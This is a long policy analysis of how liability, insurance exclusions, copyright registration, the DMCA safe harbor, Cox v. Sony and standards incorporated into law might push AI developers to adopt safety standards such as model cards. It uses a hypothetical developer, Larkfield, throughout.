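Few AI injury disputes have produced a decision on what care was reasonable, and reported decisions are a poor sample of disputes in general. Most tort claims settle, usually without a ruling on whether the defendant was careful. The cases that reach a written opinion tend to be ones that both sides thought they could win. If a patient's lawyer drops a claim or accepts less money because of a good model card, reported decisions won't show it. Similarly, Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't show how many tug owners bought radio receivers afterward, or whether fewer barges sank.

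Verdicts also come long after the conduct at issue. According to MeriTalk, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, where Ball is a fellow, described a jury having to judge what an AI developer did or failed to do ten years earlier. He said this was no way to create good industry practices.

### Exclusions, premiums and conditions

Without waiting for a verdict, an insurer can refuse to cover developers that ignore a standard, charge them more, or make compliance a condition of the policy. Saunders-Medina reports that the RAND panelists thought insurers could use these powers to demand proper documentation, testing and monitoring, though they were speaking generally, not about the terms of particular policies.

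Until recently, many companies had some AI coverage by default because ordinary liability policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers therefore absorbed losses they had never priced. Insurers had a similar problem with hacking about twenty years ago, and they responded by excluding it from standard policies and selling separate cyber insurance. AI worries them partly because a system can repeat the same error many times. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated inspection system passes an entire defective production run, and the insurer faces thousands of identical claims.

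In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

| Form | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
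| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under coverage for products and completed work |

ISO's definition of generative AI covers trained systems that can create text, images, audio, video or code. Larkfield's prescription model would almost certainly qualify, so if Larkfield's policy included the first or third form, Larkfield would have to pay the kidney patient itself.

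It is hard to tell how common the exclusions are. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write them did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 exclusion records in force by August and no admitted product (a policy from an insurer licensed by the state) to replace the lost coverage. A month later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported a similar scale. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

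John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A blanket exclusion puts no direct pressure on Larkfield to adopt a standard, because it applies whether or not Larkfield has a model card. It could still add considerable indirect pressure, because Larkfield must now pay damages that its insurer would have covered. This makes a safe harbor more valuable to Larkfield, at least until the damages exceed its assets.

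Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that some insurers may instead cover AI for a higher premium. That would encourage Larkfield to adopt a standard only if doing so lowered its premium. A few specialists already tie coverage to checks on the AI itself. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first. Another startup, AIUC, wrote its own standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for companies that pass its audit.

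Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers which found that thorough governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. They also cite research which found that Japanese nuclear operators overlooked serious dangers before the Fukushima disaster while following formal procedures. An insurer that checks only the paperwork could easily reward the same behavior in an AI developer.

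Insurers are likely to have the least influence over the largest harms, because an insurer that will not pay for a disaster has little reason to charge a developer less for making one less likely. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company also said that its current policy might not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance had already not covered all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than the disasters the company was warning about.

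## The history of copyright registration

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners whose books were not registered in time got nothing, although Anthropic had downloaded those books from the same pirate libraries. Registration is optional, but the law rewards it heavily. Over the long history of registration, Congress has changed several times what owners lose by skipping it.

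### From a condition of copyright to an option

The first federal copyright act, passed in 1790, required an author to record the title with a court clerk before publication, announce it in a newspaper and send a copy of the work to the Secretary of State. The Supreme Court held in *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834) that an author who skipped a step had no federal copyright. Protection lasted 14 years and could be renewed for another 14, an option Reese (2015) traces back to that first act.

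The 1909 Act gave copyright to anyone who published a work with a copyright notice, such as the © symbol with a name and date. An owner who published without the notice generally lost the copyright. Owners now needed to register mainly to sue, and to renew the copyright after 28 years.

The 1976 Act went much further and protected a work from the moment its author wrote it down or recorded it. Sprigman's *Reform(aliz)ing Copyright* (2004) describes this as a move from "conditional" to "unconditional" copyright and a break with almost two centuries of practice.

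The remaining obstacle was the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Since 1908 it has barred member countries from making foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration, notice and renewal. The United States stayed out for about a century, partly because it wanted to keep its formalities. Phenomenal World (2019) recounts that Barbara Ringer, a former head of the Copyright Office, saw "intellectual shortsightedness, political isolationism, and narrow economic self interest" in the country's record on international copyright. In 1988 Congress passed the changes needed to join, making notice optional and letting owners of foreign works sue without registering. The treaty lets each country set rules for its own authors' works, so Congress could keep the registration requirement for American ones.

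| Law | How an owner got a copyright | What an owner lost by not registering |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 Act | Recorded the title, announced it and deposited a copy | The copyright itself |
| 1909 Act | Published with a notice | The right to sue until registration, and the second term |
| 1976 Act | Wrote the work down or recorded it, and put a notice on published copies | The right to sue until registration, and the best remedies for earlier infringement |
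| 1988 amendments | Wrote the work down or recorded it | The same, except that owners of foreign works could sue |

### Sections 411(a) and 412

Two sections of the current Copyright Act pressure owners to register. Section 411(a) bars a lawsuit over a "United States work" until the owner has registered it. However, an owner can also sue if the Copyright Office has refused a proper application, as Shearman & Sterling's *Supreme Court Holds That Copyright Claimant Cannot Commence Litigation* (2019) explains.

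Lower courts had disagreed about whether copyright owners could sue as soon as they applied for registration. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019). Fourth Estate, a news organization, sued a website that had licensed its articles and kept them online after canceling the license. Fourth Estate had applied to register the articles, but the Copyright Office had not yet acted, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019). The justices unanimously affirmed the dismissal of the suit, holding that an owner must wait for the Office to grant or refuse the application. The Congressional Research Service's *When Can Copyright Holders Sue?* (2019) calls this rule the "registration approach."

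Section 411(a)'s registration requirement often does no more than delay a lawsuit. The Court also held that an owner who has registered can recover for infringement that occurred before registration (Faegre Baker Daniels, *Supreme Court Decides Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC*, 2019). The Copyright Office has offered faster processing for $800 to people about to sue. An owner can therefore wait to register until a dispute arises.

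Section 412 gives owners a reason to register earlier. Its text, in FindLaw's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. Courts can award statutory damages without proof of what the infringement cost the owner. A French novelist who hasn't registered can sue in an American court but cannot claim statutory damages there, because the section also covers foreign works.

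### The value of registering one photograph

Suppose a commercial website copies a photograph without permission. The photographer would have licensed it for $400, and the site made no profit that she can trace to the photograph. She is sure to win in court, but her lawyer would charge $30,000 to take the case to judgment.

If she registered late, she can recover her actual damages, which are $400. If she registered in time, she can instead choose statutory damages, which currently range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful and as little as $200 if the infringer reasonably believed the use was lawful. The most common award is $750, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025).

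| | Registered in time | Registered late |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $750 | $400 |
| Her legal fees | $30,000, which the court may make the website pay | $30,000, which she pays |
| Her net result | A gain of $750, or a loss of $29,250 if the court refuses fees | A loss of $29,600 |

The possibility of recovering legal fees matters far more than the extra $350 in damages, because without it she can't afford to bring the case. It also makes the website willing to pay more to avoid a trial, since a timely registration raises what it might owe her from $400 to $30,750, on top of its own legal fees. It might well offer her $3,000 to settle.

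The filing fee for a single work has been $45 or $65 in recent years. If registration would turn a worthless infringement claim into a $3,000 settlement, a $65 fee is worth paying when the chance of such an infringement exceeds about 2%. Larkfield makes the same kind of comparison when deciding whether to publish a model card.

Section 412 has less influence over owners with large, provable losses. A film studio that can prove $2 million in lost sales has reason to sue even without statutory damages. Since 2022, small claimants have also been able to go to the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal within the Copyright Office. The Board can award up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work registered late, though a defendant can refuse to take part.

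### Who registers

From 1790 to 1800, few authors registered their works, even though they got no copyright without registration. *How to Reform Copyright* (2021) reports 779 registrations for about 15,000 published works, or roughly 5%. In the 19th century the share was about half. For most of the 20th century, owners renewed only about 15% of copyrights, so the other 85% ended after 28 years.

The early figure is evidence against expecting a strong legal reward to produce near-universal adoption. Congress could hardly have penalized unregistered authors more heavily, yet about 95% of works went unregistered. Presumably most were sermons, pamphlets and similar works that nobody was going to reprint for profit, so their authors had no reason to pay for protection.

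The same is true of most works today. *Claiming the Copyright* (Reid, 2016) quotes a 2014 analysis by Dotan Oliar and colleagues, who point out that people create millions of emails, posts and photographs every day and register almost none of them. Many of these works are not made for profit, and for others the cost and trouble of registering exceed the expected benefit. Modern registration rates can't be compared with older ones, because copyright now covers almost everything anyone writes.

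Some creators with more at stake also don't register. The Copyright Alliance's *This One Weird Trick Could Improve Copyright Registration* attributes this to the fee and to an application question about whether the work is "published." The legal meaning of that term is far from obvious for something posted online, and many creators give up at that point. Samuelson, in *Incentives for Copyright Registration & Recordation*, argued that the government needs to strengthen the incentives to register, which suggests that section 412 had not already made registration mandatory in practice.

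Since 2005, Congress has also let owners of some kinds of unfinished work preregister it, which allows them to sue over leaks before release. Hardly any industry wanted this option, and music, publishing and software companies have barely used it in their ordinary business. Many of those who did use it applied only after the infringement, or at least a dispute, had begun.

### Sprigman's filter

Sprigman considers low take-up a benefit of the old system. Owners who expected to earn less from a copyright than it cost to register or renew didn't bother, so the public could use their works freely, and the owners lost little by their own estimate. Registration also left a record of whom to ask for permission. Now that copyright is automatic, a forgotten pamphlet gets the same long protection as a bestseller, and anyone who wants to reprint it may have trouble finding the owner.

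*How to Reform Copyright* cites some evidence that most copyrights lose their value early. A study of copyrights registered in 1934 found that half were worthless after 10 years and 90% after 43 years.

But a low renewal rate does not show that every lapsed copyright lacked value to its owner, because owners can also miss a deadline by mistake. The owner of *It's a Wonderful Life* failed to renew its copyright in 1974, apparently through a clerical error, and television stations began showing the film without paying for it. The renewal requirement also favors companies with lawyers and filing systems over individuals who must work out for themselves what "published" means.

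Another objection is that Berne prohibits formalities. Sprigman designed his proposals to comply with the treaty, and he argues in a later article, *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities*, that it leaves countries largely free to limit remedies. Owners of unregistered works could still recover the reasonable value of a license, but they couldn't recover the infringer's profits or get an injunction (a court order to stop the infringement). Section 412 is a milder American rule of the same kind. Still, the treaty protects the "exercise" of rights as well as their existence, and an author who can't stop an infringer may have little ability to exercise those rights.

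### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded about seven million book files from two pirate libraries, LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. Three writers, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on the writers' books was fair use and so did not infringe their copyrights. But he found that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, at least on the evidence so far.

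He then had to decide whose claims could go forward together. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), he limited the class to owners of books that met three conditions:

- The book had an ISBN or the Amazon equivalent, so that the parties could identify it.
- Someone had registered it within five years of publication. A certificate that early creates a rebuttable presumption that the copyright is valid.
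- Someone had registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication. This follows section 412.

Alsup explained that with these limits every class member could claim statutory damages, so they would not conflict with a group "confined to actual damages." Neither side had asked for this exact definition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

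The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic faced a theoretical maximum of about $72 billion at $150,000 per work, and about $360 million at the $750 minimum. Anthropic's lawyers had argued against a class action by saying that statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case," as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. That argument was reasonable for registered books. But without statutory damages, the owner of an unregistered book could do little alone, because actual damages might be a modest license fee or perhaps just the price of an ebook.

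The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, about three months before trial, and Anthropic denied wrongdoing. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) put the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. Authors typically have to share the money with their publishers, often equally.

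Most of the files Anthropic downloaded did not result in a payment to anyone. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* summarizes the settlement website's explanation that about three million files were duplicates and another 2.5 million works were in languages other than English, mostly without US registration. That left about 1.5 million works in English, at least two-thirds of which were not on the settlement's list. Many of these were left off because their registration was missing or late, but some books had no ISBN and some files were corrupt, so it is hard to say how many owners missed a payment solely for lack of registration.

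Some authors lost out because of their publishers' mistakes. Many publishers had never registered books even though their contracts required it, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025). Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* identifies Macmillan as one publisher that had not registered some of its titles. Contributors to anthologies had a similar problem. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that a publisher's registration of the whole book usually doesn't cover a short story whose author kept the copyright.

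Several owners, including a group of Italian publishers, asked the court to widen the list. The court refused but preserved their claims, so they can still sue Anthropic themselves. They would mostly do so without the prospect of the statutory damages or attorney's fees that made the class action threatening.

The case shows that registration can be worth far more than it costs, since a fee of $65 or less secured a share in a payment of about $3,000. It is weaker evidence that such payments lead more owners to register, because these owners had decided whether to register years before anyone knew of the downloads. A rise in timely registrations since 2025, especially at the publishers that had been careless about registering, would be better evidence that the money changed behavior.

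Registration also did not keep the listed books from being pirated, because Anthropic downloaded registered and unregistered books alike. The size of the settlement may deter the next company, which would benefit unregistered authors too. A company that wanted to copy only unregistered books would have to sort through millions of files to find them.

### How far the analogy holds

Registration is a condition on claimants, so it is closer to the hypothetical rule on doctored pictures than to a safe harbor for developers. That rule could easily repeat the unfairness in *Bartz*, where authors lost $3,000 because a publisher had not filed a form. A photographer might similarly lose the extra damages because a picture agency had removed the record of the picture's origin.

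Registration is also far cheaper than most AI standards are likely to be. Larkfield's hypothetical model card costs $3 million a year, about 46,000 times the $65 registration fee. Even at $65, most creators don't register their work. A developer could still choose to comply with an AI standard, because it has much more at stake than someone posting holiday photographs.

A court can check a registration by looking up its number and date. In *Bartz* the parties agreed that every work on the list met the conditions, so claimants had to prove only that they owned the rights. Some disputes remained. Courthouse News Service reported in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) that one class member objected to the list because it treated each registration number as a single work, however many books it covered. A model card is much harder to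 check. A judge can see that Larkfield published one, but would need experts to assess whether the dosing tests were sound.

Paper compliance is also a minor problem for copyright registration, because the law mainly requires the paperwork itself. The Copyright Office needs to know who claims a work and when it was published, and it doesn't have to judge the work's quality. Paper compliance is a bigger problem for AI safety standards, because a developer can publish a complete model card on time that contains no useful information.

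The filter also works differently for AI. Copyright owners who register tend to be those who expect their works to be worth copying. Similarly, developers who join a safe harbor will tend to be those who expect expensive lawsuits, and a developer may expect them because its model is dangerous. Under the adoption rule, if a card doesn't change the model's behavior, doubling the chance of harm doubles the value of the protection. A long list of participating developers would therefore be poor evidence that they are more careful than other developers.

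The deadline in section 412 would transfer more easily. Owners can wait until they want to sue to register under section 411(a), but to meet section 412 they must register before they know whether anyone will copy their work. A legislature could likewise make protection depend on Larkfield having published its card before the doctor signed the prescription, perhaps with a short grace period for new models. Without such a deadline, Larkfield could save its $3 million a year and write a card only after a patient's lawyer called.

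## The history of the DMCA safe harbor

In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 512 to the Copyright Act. Section 512 frees an online service from paying damages for its users' infringement if the service meets certain conditions, including some formal steps.

Copyright owners and internet companies disagreed about whether a website is responsible for what its users post. Copyright owners wanted the law to treat websites like publishers, who are liable for what they print. Internet companies replied that nobody could check millions of posts the way an editor checks a magazine, as Urban, Karaganis and Schofield recount in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016).

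### The steps for a host

Suppose a video site, Tarnside, lets anyone post clips. A user posts a skateboarding video and, without a license, uses a singer's recording as the soundtrack. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out what Tarnside has to do to avoid owing the singer money.

Tarnside needs a designated agent to receive complaints before any arrive. The agent's contact details must appear on Tarnside's site and in the Copyright Office's public directory. The Office has charged $6 for a listing.

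The singer then sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the recording and gives the video's location and her contact details. She must state that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. But the penalty of perjury applies only to her claim that she may act for the copyright owner, and a sender is liable for damage only if she knowingly misrepresents that a video infringes, so a sender who is merely careless risks very little.

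Tarnside must remove the video "expeditiously," for which the section sets no number of days, and promptly tell the user. He can send a counter-notice, swearing that he believes the removal was a mistake and accepting that the singer may sue him in federal court. Tarnside forwards it to her and restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless she has sued him by then. If Tarnside follows these steps in good faith, the user can't hold it liable for the removal, even if his video was lawful.

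Tarnside also needs a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances." It must tell users about the policy and reasonably implement it, but the section does not specify how many complaints make someone a repeat infringer.

A host can lose its protection without receiving any notice. If Tarnside's staff know that a video infringes, or know facts that make this apparent, they have to remove it promptly. Tarnside also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It doesn't have to search for infringing videos. In Viacom's $1 billion suit against YouTube, a federal appeals court held in 2012 that general awareness of infringement doesn't disqualify a host unless it knows about particular infringing clips, which gives hosts some reason not to look for them.

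The statute does not require Tarnside to do any of this. Tarnside would not break the law by having no agent and no policy, and a court cannot count the omission against its other defenses. Section 512 is worded as an immunity ("shall not be liable") but works as an affirmative defense.

### Why hosts complied

Suppose record labels find 1,000 of their songs on Tarnside. If a court held Tarnside liable, statutory damages would be at least $750,000 in an ordinary case and could reach $150 million if the infringement was willful. Even a 2% yearly chance of the larger sum is an expected loss of $3 million a year, enough to pay many people to read notices. In the adoption formula, *L* was very large and *c* was modest.

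The incentives also favor removal in doubtful cases. Tarnside may owe up to $150,000 if it leaves up an infringing video, while taking down a lawful one annoys one user, who can't sue.

Urban and her colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. The services described the safe harbor as fundamental to their survival, because statutory damages could easily put a company out of business. One respondent called it the "foundational legal enabler of online services." The responses are good evidence of why hosts comply, but they don't cover every service, and companies that ignore the DMCA are probably underrepresented because they are unlikely to volunteer.

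Foreign piracy sites provide a rough comparison. Copyright owners told the researchers that sites beyond the reach of American courts do not comply with takedown requirements, as the theory predicts for hosts with no background liability. But many of those sites exist for piracy and would lose their business if they complied, so liability can't explain the whole difference.

A host may still have to pay to prove in court that it qualifies for the safe harbor. The video site Veoh won its safe harbor case against Universal Music, but it went bankrupt, partly because of its legal bills, before an appeals court confirmed the victory.

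### The quality of the notices

Most of the services in the interviews, which the researchers called "DMCA Classic," still received few enough notices for people to review them. Some large copyright owners and their contractors run software that searches the internet for copies of the owners' works and sends a notice for each one it finds. Another group of services, "DMCA Auto," received so many of these automated notices that they used software to process them.

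To check the notices, Urban and colleagues took a random sample of about 1,800 removal requests (Karaganis and Urban, 2015, *The rise of the robo notice*) and read each one by hand with a team of law students. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that companies, mainly Google, had passed to a public archive called Lumen over six months.

Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In 4% of the requests, the targeted material did not match the work that the sender said it infringed, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had adequately identified the work or the material. About 7% raised a question of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. All of the sampled requests appeared to be automated.

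Requests to Google Image Search, which the researchers sampled separately, came mostly from individuals and small businesses. Seventy percent raised serious questions about their validity. But one person had sent 53% of all the requests in this sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share is roughly 36%, still higher than among the automated requests.

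A badly written notice can still point to a pirated film, so these figures do not mean that 30% of removals suppress lawful speech. Over two-thirds of the requests in the main sample concerned sites for finding torrents or other files, and nearly all the requests in that sample asked a search engine to remove a link, not a host to remove a file. Google helped fund the research and has an interest in showing that the notices it receives are poor, although the researchers say that no funder directed the work or reviewed it before release.

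### Content ID and other extra measures

Susan Morse's work on safe harbors suggests that firms will do only what the protection requires. The DMCA Classic hosts roughly did that. Others, which the researchers called "DMCA Plus," went well beyond the requirements by filtering uploads, blocking files they had removed before, or letting trusted copyright owners take material down directly.

The best-known example is Content ID, which YouTube introduced in 2007, the year Viacom sued. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the system compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and collect the advertising money. If Tarnside had such a system, the singer might well prefer a share of the skateboarding video's revenue to a takedown.

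YouTube reported about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, but won about 60% of the disputes that were resolved. The low dispute rate may mean that most claims were right, or that most uploaders did not know how to object or thought it wasn't worth the trouble. The disputed claims are not a random sample, so we can't use the 60% figure to estimate how many of the other claims were wrong.

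Section 512 does not require filtering, so YouTube's filtering system, Content ID, is not straightforward evidence of the safe harbor's influence. YouTube also wanted licenses from record labels and film studios, and it faced a billion-dollar lawsuit. The interviews suggest that the volume of notices led other hosts to take similar steps, since companies that automated their handling of notices tended to add further measures to cope.

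Smaller hosts worried that these extra measures would become necessary for protection, through court rulings or custom. They could not afford to build such systems, and they feared the effect on their users' speech. Small AI developers could face the same problem if the largest developers run elaborate evaluations.

### Private ordering or overremoval

On a favorable reading, private companies settled a great many disputes without a regulator and mostly without courts. A notice is far cheaper than a lawsuit. By 2016, copyright owners had probably sent billions of removal requests, and Urban and colleagues found that the basic system worked well for most hosts. Several other countries have copied the system.

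Critics reply that the system costs little to run partly because material is removed without anyone first determining whether it infringes. Counter-notices are supposed to correct mistakes, but interviewees described them as impractical and rarely used, and the researchers found none in their samples. To file one, a user has to give his accuser his name and address and agree that he can be sued in federal court. He must then wait at least ten business days for the material to be restored, so a political video removed a week before an election would stay offline until after the vote.

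In a 2020 review of section 512, the Copyright Office concluded that the balance had tilted against copyright owners. It thought courts had been too generous to online services on several points, including what counts as knowledge of infringement and how firmly a host must deal with repeat infringers. It recommended that Congress adjust the section rather than replace it.

The Copyright Office and the critics can both be right, because a system can remove lawful videos from cooperative hosts while leaving large amounts of piracy on sites that ignore it. There is strong evidence that hosts adopted the procedure, but much weaker evidence about its results, because most notices and responses are private and nobody can observe how much infringement there would have been without section 512. The critics have shown that hosts have a strong incentive to remove too much, but not how much lawful speech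 they have removed.

### Standard technical measures

The closest precedent for tying legal protection to an AI standard is a less familiar condition in section 512(i). A service qualifies for protection only if it "accommodates and does not interfere with standard technical measures." These are technical tools that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works, and they must meet three requirements:

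- A broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers developed the tool in an open, fair, voluntary process across several industries.
- Anyone can obtain it on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.
- It does not impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems.

The Copyright Office found in its 2020 review, 22 years after the DMCA passed, that no tool had gained recognition as a standard technical measure. Consultations in 2022 did not produce one. In *Gardner v. CafePress* (2014), an artist argued that the identifying data embedded in image files was such a measure, and that a merchandise site had interfered with it by deleting the data from uploads. A federal judge in California found the argument strong enough to go to trial but did not decide whether the artist was right.

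The main difficulty is that standard technical measures require the hosts' agreement, and agreeing leaves the hosts worse off. As long as no such measure exists, Tarnside automatically meets the condition that it accommodate them. Joining a consensus would give it no new protection and would add a way to lose the protection it has. The rule that hosts need not monitor their users also has an exception for standard technical measures, so an agreement could oblige Tarnside to search for infringement.

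Section 512 also puts no one in charge of starting the process or declaring that a consensus exists. Content ID would probably fail the definition despite its wide use, because YouTube developed it privately. In 2022 two senators introduced the SMART Copyright Act, which would have let the Librarian of Congress designate technical measures for services to accommodate. That would have ended the hosts' veto, but the bill did not pass.

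A legislature could easily repeat this mistake with AI. Suppose Larkfield's state gave developers protection immediately, provided they follow any testing standard that developers and patients' groups later agree on. Larkfield would be better off never agreeing to one. If the protection began only once a standard existed, Larkfield would want one quickly, but it would also want a weak one. The state could avoid both problems by naming a published standard in the statute, if a good one exists.

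Content provenance may revive the question of what counts as a "standard technical measure" in copyright law. A photographer could argue that the C2PA standard, which came from a coalition of technology and media companies, meets the DMCA's definition. If a court agreed, a host that stripped C2PA records from uploaded pictures would risk losing its whole safe harbor. The host could reasonably reply that a coalition's specification is not the same as a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers.

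### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications is an internet service provider with about six million subscribers. It carries data and doesn't host files, so it has nothing to take down. To qualify for the safe harbor, it mainly needed a working policy for disconnecting repeat infringers.

Cox's written policy made a subscriber "subject to termination" after 13 notices about one account. In a case brought by the music company BMG, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that Cox had not reasonably implemented the policy, because employees had disconnected some repeat infringers and then promptly reconnected them. Having a written policy was not enough, and Cox lost the safe harbor for the period in question.

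Sony and other music companies then sued Cox over 10,017 works. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the music companies' contractor had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. In that time, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices. Both sets of figures can be true, although subscribers who stopped attracting notices may have learned to hide their downloads.

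A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 per work. It found Cox vicariously liable, which requires profiting directly from infringement one could have stopped. The appeals court threw out that finding because Cox charged subscribers a flat fee whether or not they infringed. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox kept serving people it knew would infringe, but ordered the damages recalculated.

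On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and failing to prevent it are not enough.

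| An internet provider that… | Appeals court's rule | Supreme Court's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly serves repeat infringers and has no working policy | Liable | Not liable |
| Has a working policy but still serves some infringers | Protected by the safe harbor | Not liable, with or without the safe harbor |
| Promotes its service for piracy | Liable | Liable, and probably outside the safe harbor |

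Sony had argued that this outcome would leave the safe harbor with no effect. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability" and does not itself make anyone liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because Sony couldn't prove that Cox meant to help infringers. But she wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." Congress had used the threat of liability to get providers to take reasonable steps, and in her view the majority had removed the threat.

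Her account of the incentives is persuasive, whether or not one accepts the legal reasoning. She pointed out that a provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. She added that the safe harbor would not help a provider that promotes piracy, because such a provider could hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against it. The safe harbor therefore does not cover most of the liability that internet providers still face. Cox's own lawyer conceded at argument that the safe harbor would not do anything in the future.

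### Conduct after the ruling

In the adoption formula, *q*₀ for an internet provider has fallen close to zero, and the value of the safe harbor's protection has fallen with it. The theory predicts that providers will disconnect fewer infringers, especially since they lose a paying customer with each disconnection.

So far, the clearest change is in how copyright owners behave. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that record labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice within weeks, and that film companies dropped a similar one against the provider RCN. RCN has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the last major-label case of this kind. These withdrawals confirm that the threat of liability has shrunk, but they don't show whether providers have stopped warning or disconnecting customers.

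There are mostly predictions about how the Supreme Court's ruling in Cox v. Sony will affect service providers' efforts to curb infringement. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators in May that the ruling had reduced companies' "incentives" to do so, as reported in Complete Music Update's *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law* (2026). Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, correctly replies that the decision did not tell providers to ignore infringement, but this doesn't answer her point about incentives. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most service providers to keep following the DMCA as an extra layer of protection.

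Mass Law Blog argues that the ruling undermines takedowns too, since a host that ignores notices is no longer liable for contributing to infringement unless it promotes the infringement. That may well be right, but a host stores the files itself and may earn advertising money from them, so it still risks claims of direct or vicarious infringement. Large hosts also operate in countries with their own rules, such as India, where platforms' immunity is conditional. And they have already paid for their takedown systems, so continuing costs less than starting. If the theory is right, disconnections by internet providers should fall first, while takedowns by established hosts should change little. New hosts that have yet to build a system would be an especially good test.

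Congress could restore providers' incentive to meet the DMCA's conditions by widening liability, or it could make those conditions compulsory in some cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists both options. Members of both chambers have also proposed letting courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. A provider would have to obey such an order whether or not it wanted a safe harbor.

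The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to win suits against companies, including generative AI companies, whose tools some customers use to infringe copyright. Protection from such suits would therefore no longer be much of an incentive if Congress wanted makers of image generators to attach provenance records. Companies would still highly value protection from suits over their own copying, like the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

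## The history of technical standards written into law

The DMCA's condition on technical measures failed partly because Congress waited for private groups to agree on a standard. Lawmakers more often name a standard that already exists, in one of two main ways. US agencies cite the standard in a regulation, which makes its text binding (incorporation by reference). The European Union usually leaves the standard optional, but regulators presume that a product meeting it also meets the matching legal requirement (presumption of conformity).

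Suppose a private body has published a test for dosing errors, and Larkfield would rather use a test of its own.

| | Incorporation by reference | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Can Larkfield use its own test? | Not unless the regulation allows alternatives | Yes, if it can show that it meets the legal requirement |
| What does it lose by ignoring the standard? | It breaks the law and risks a penalty | The presumption |
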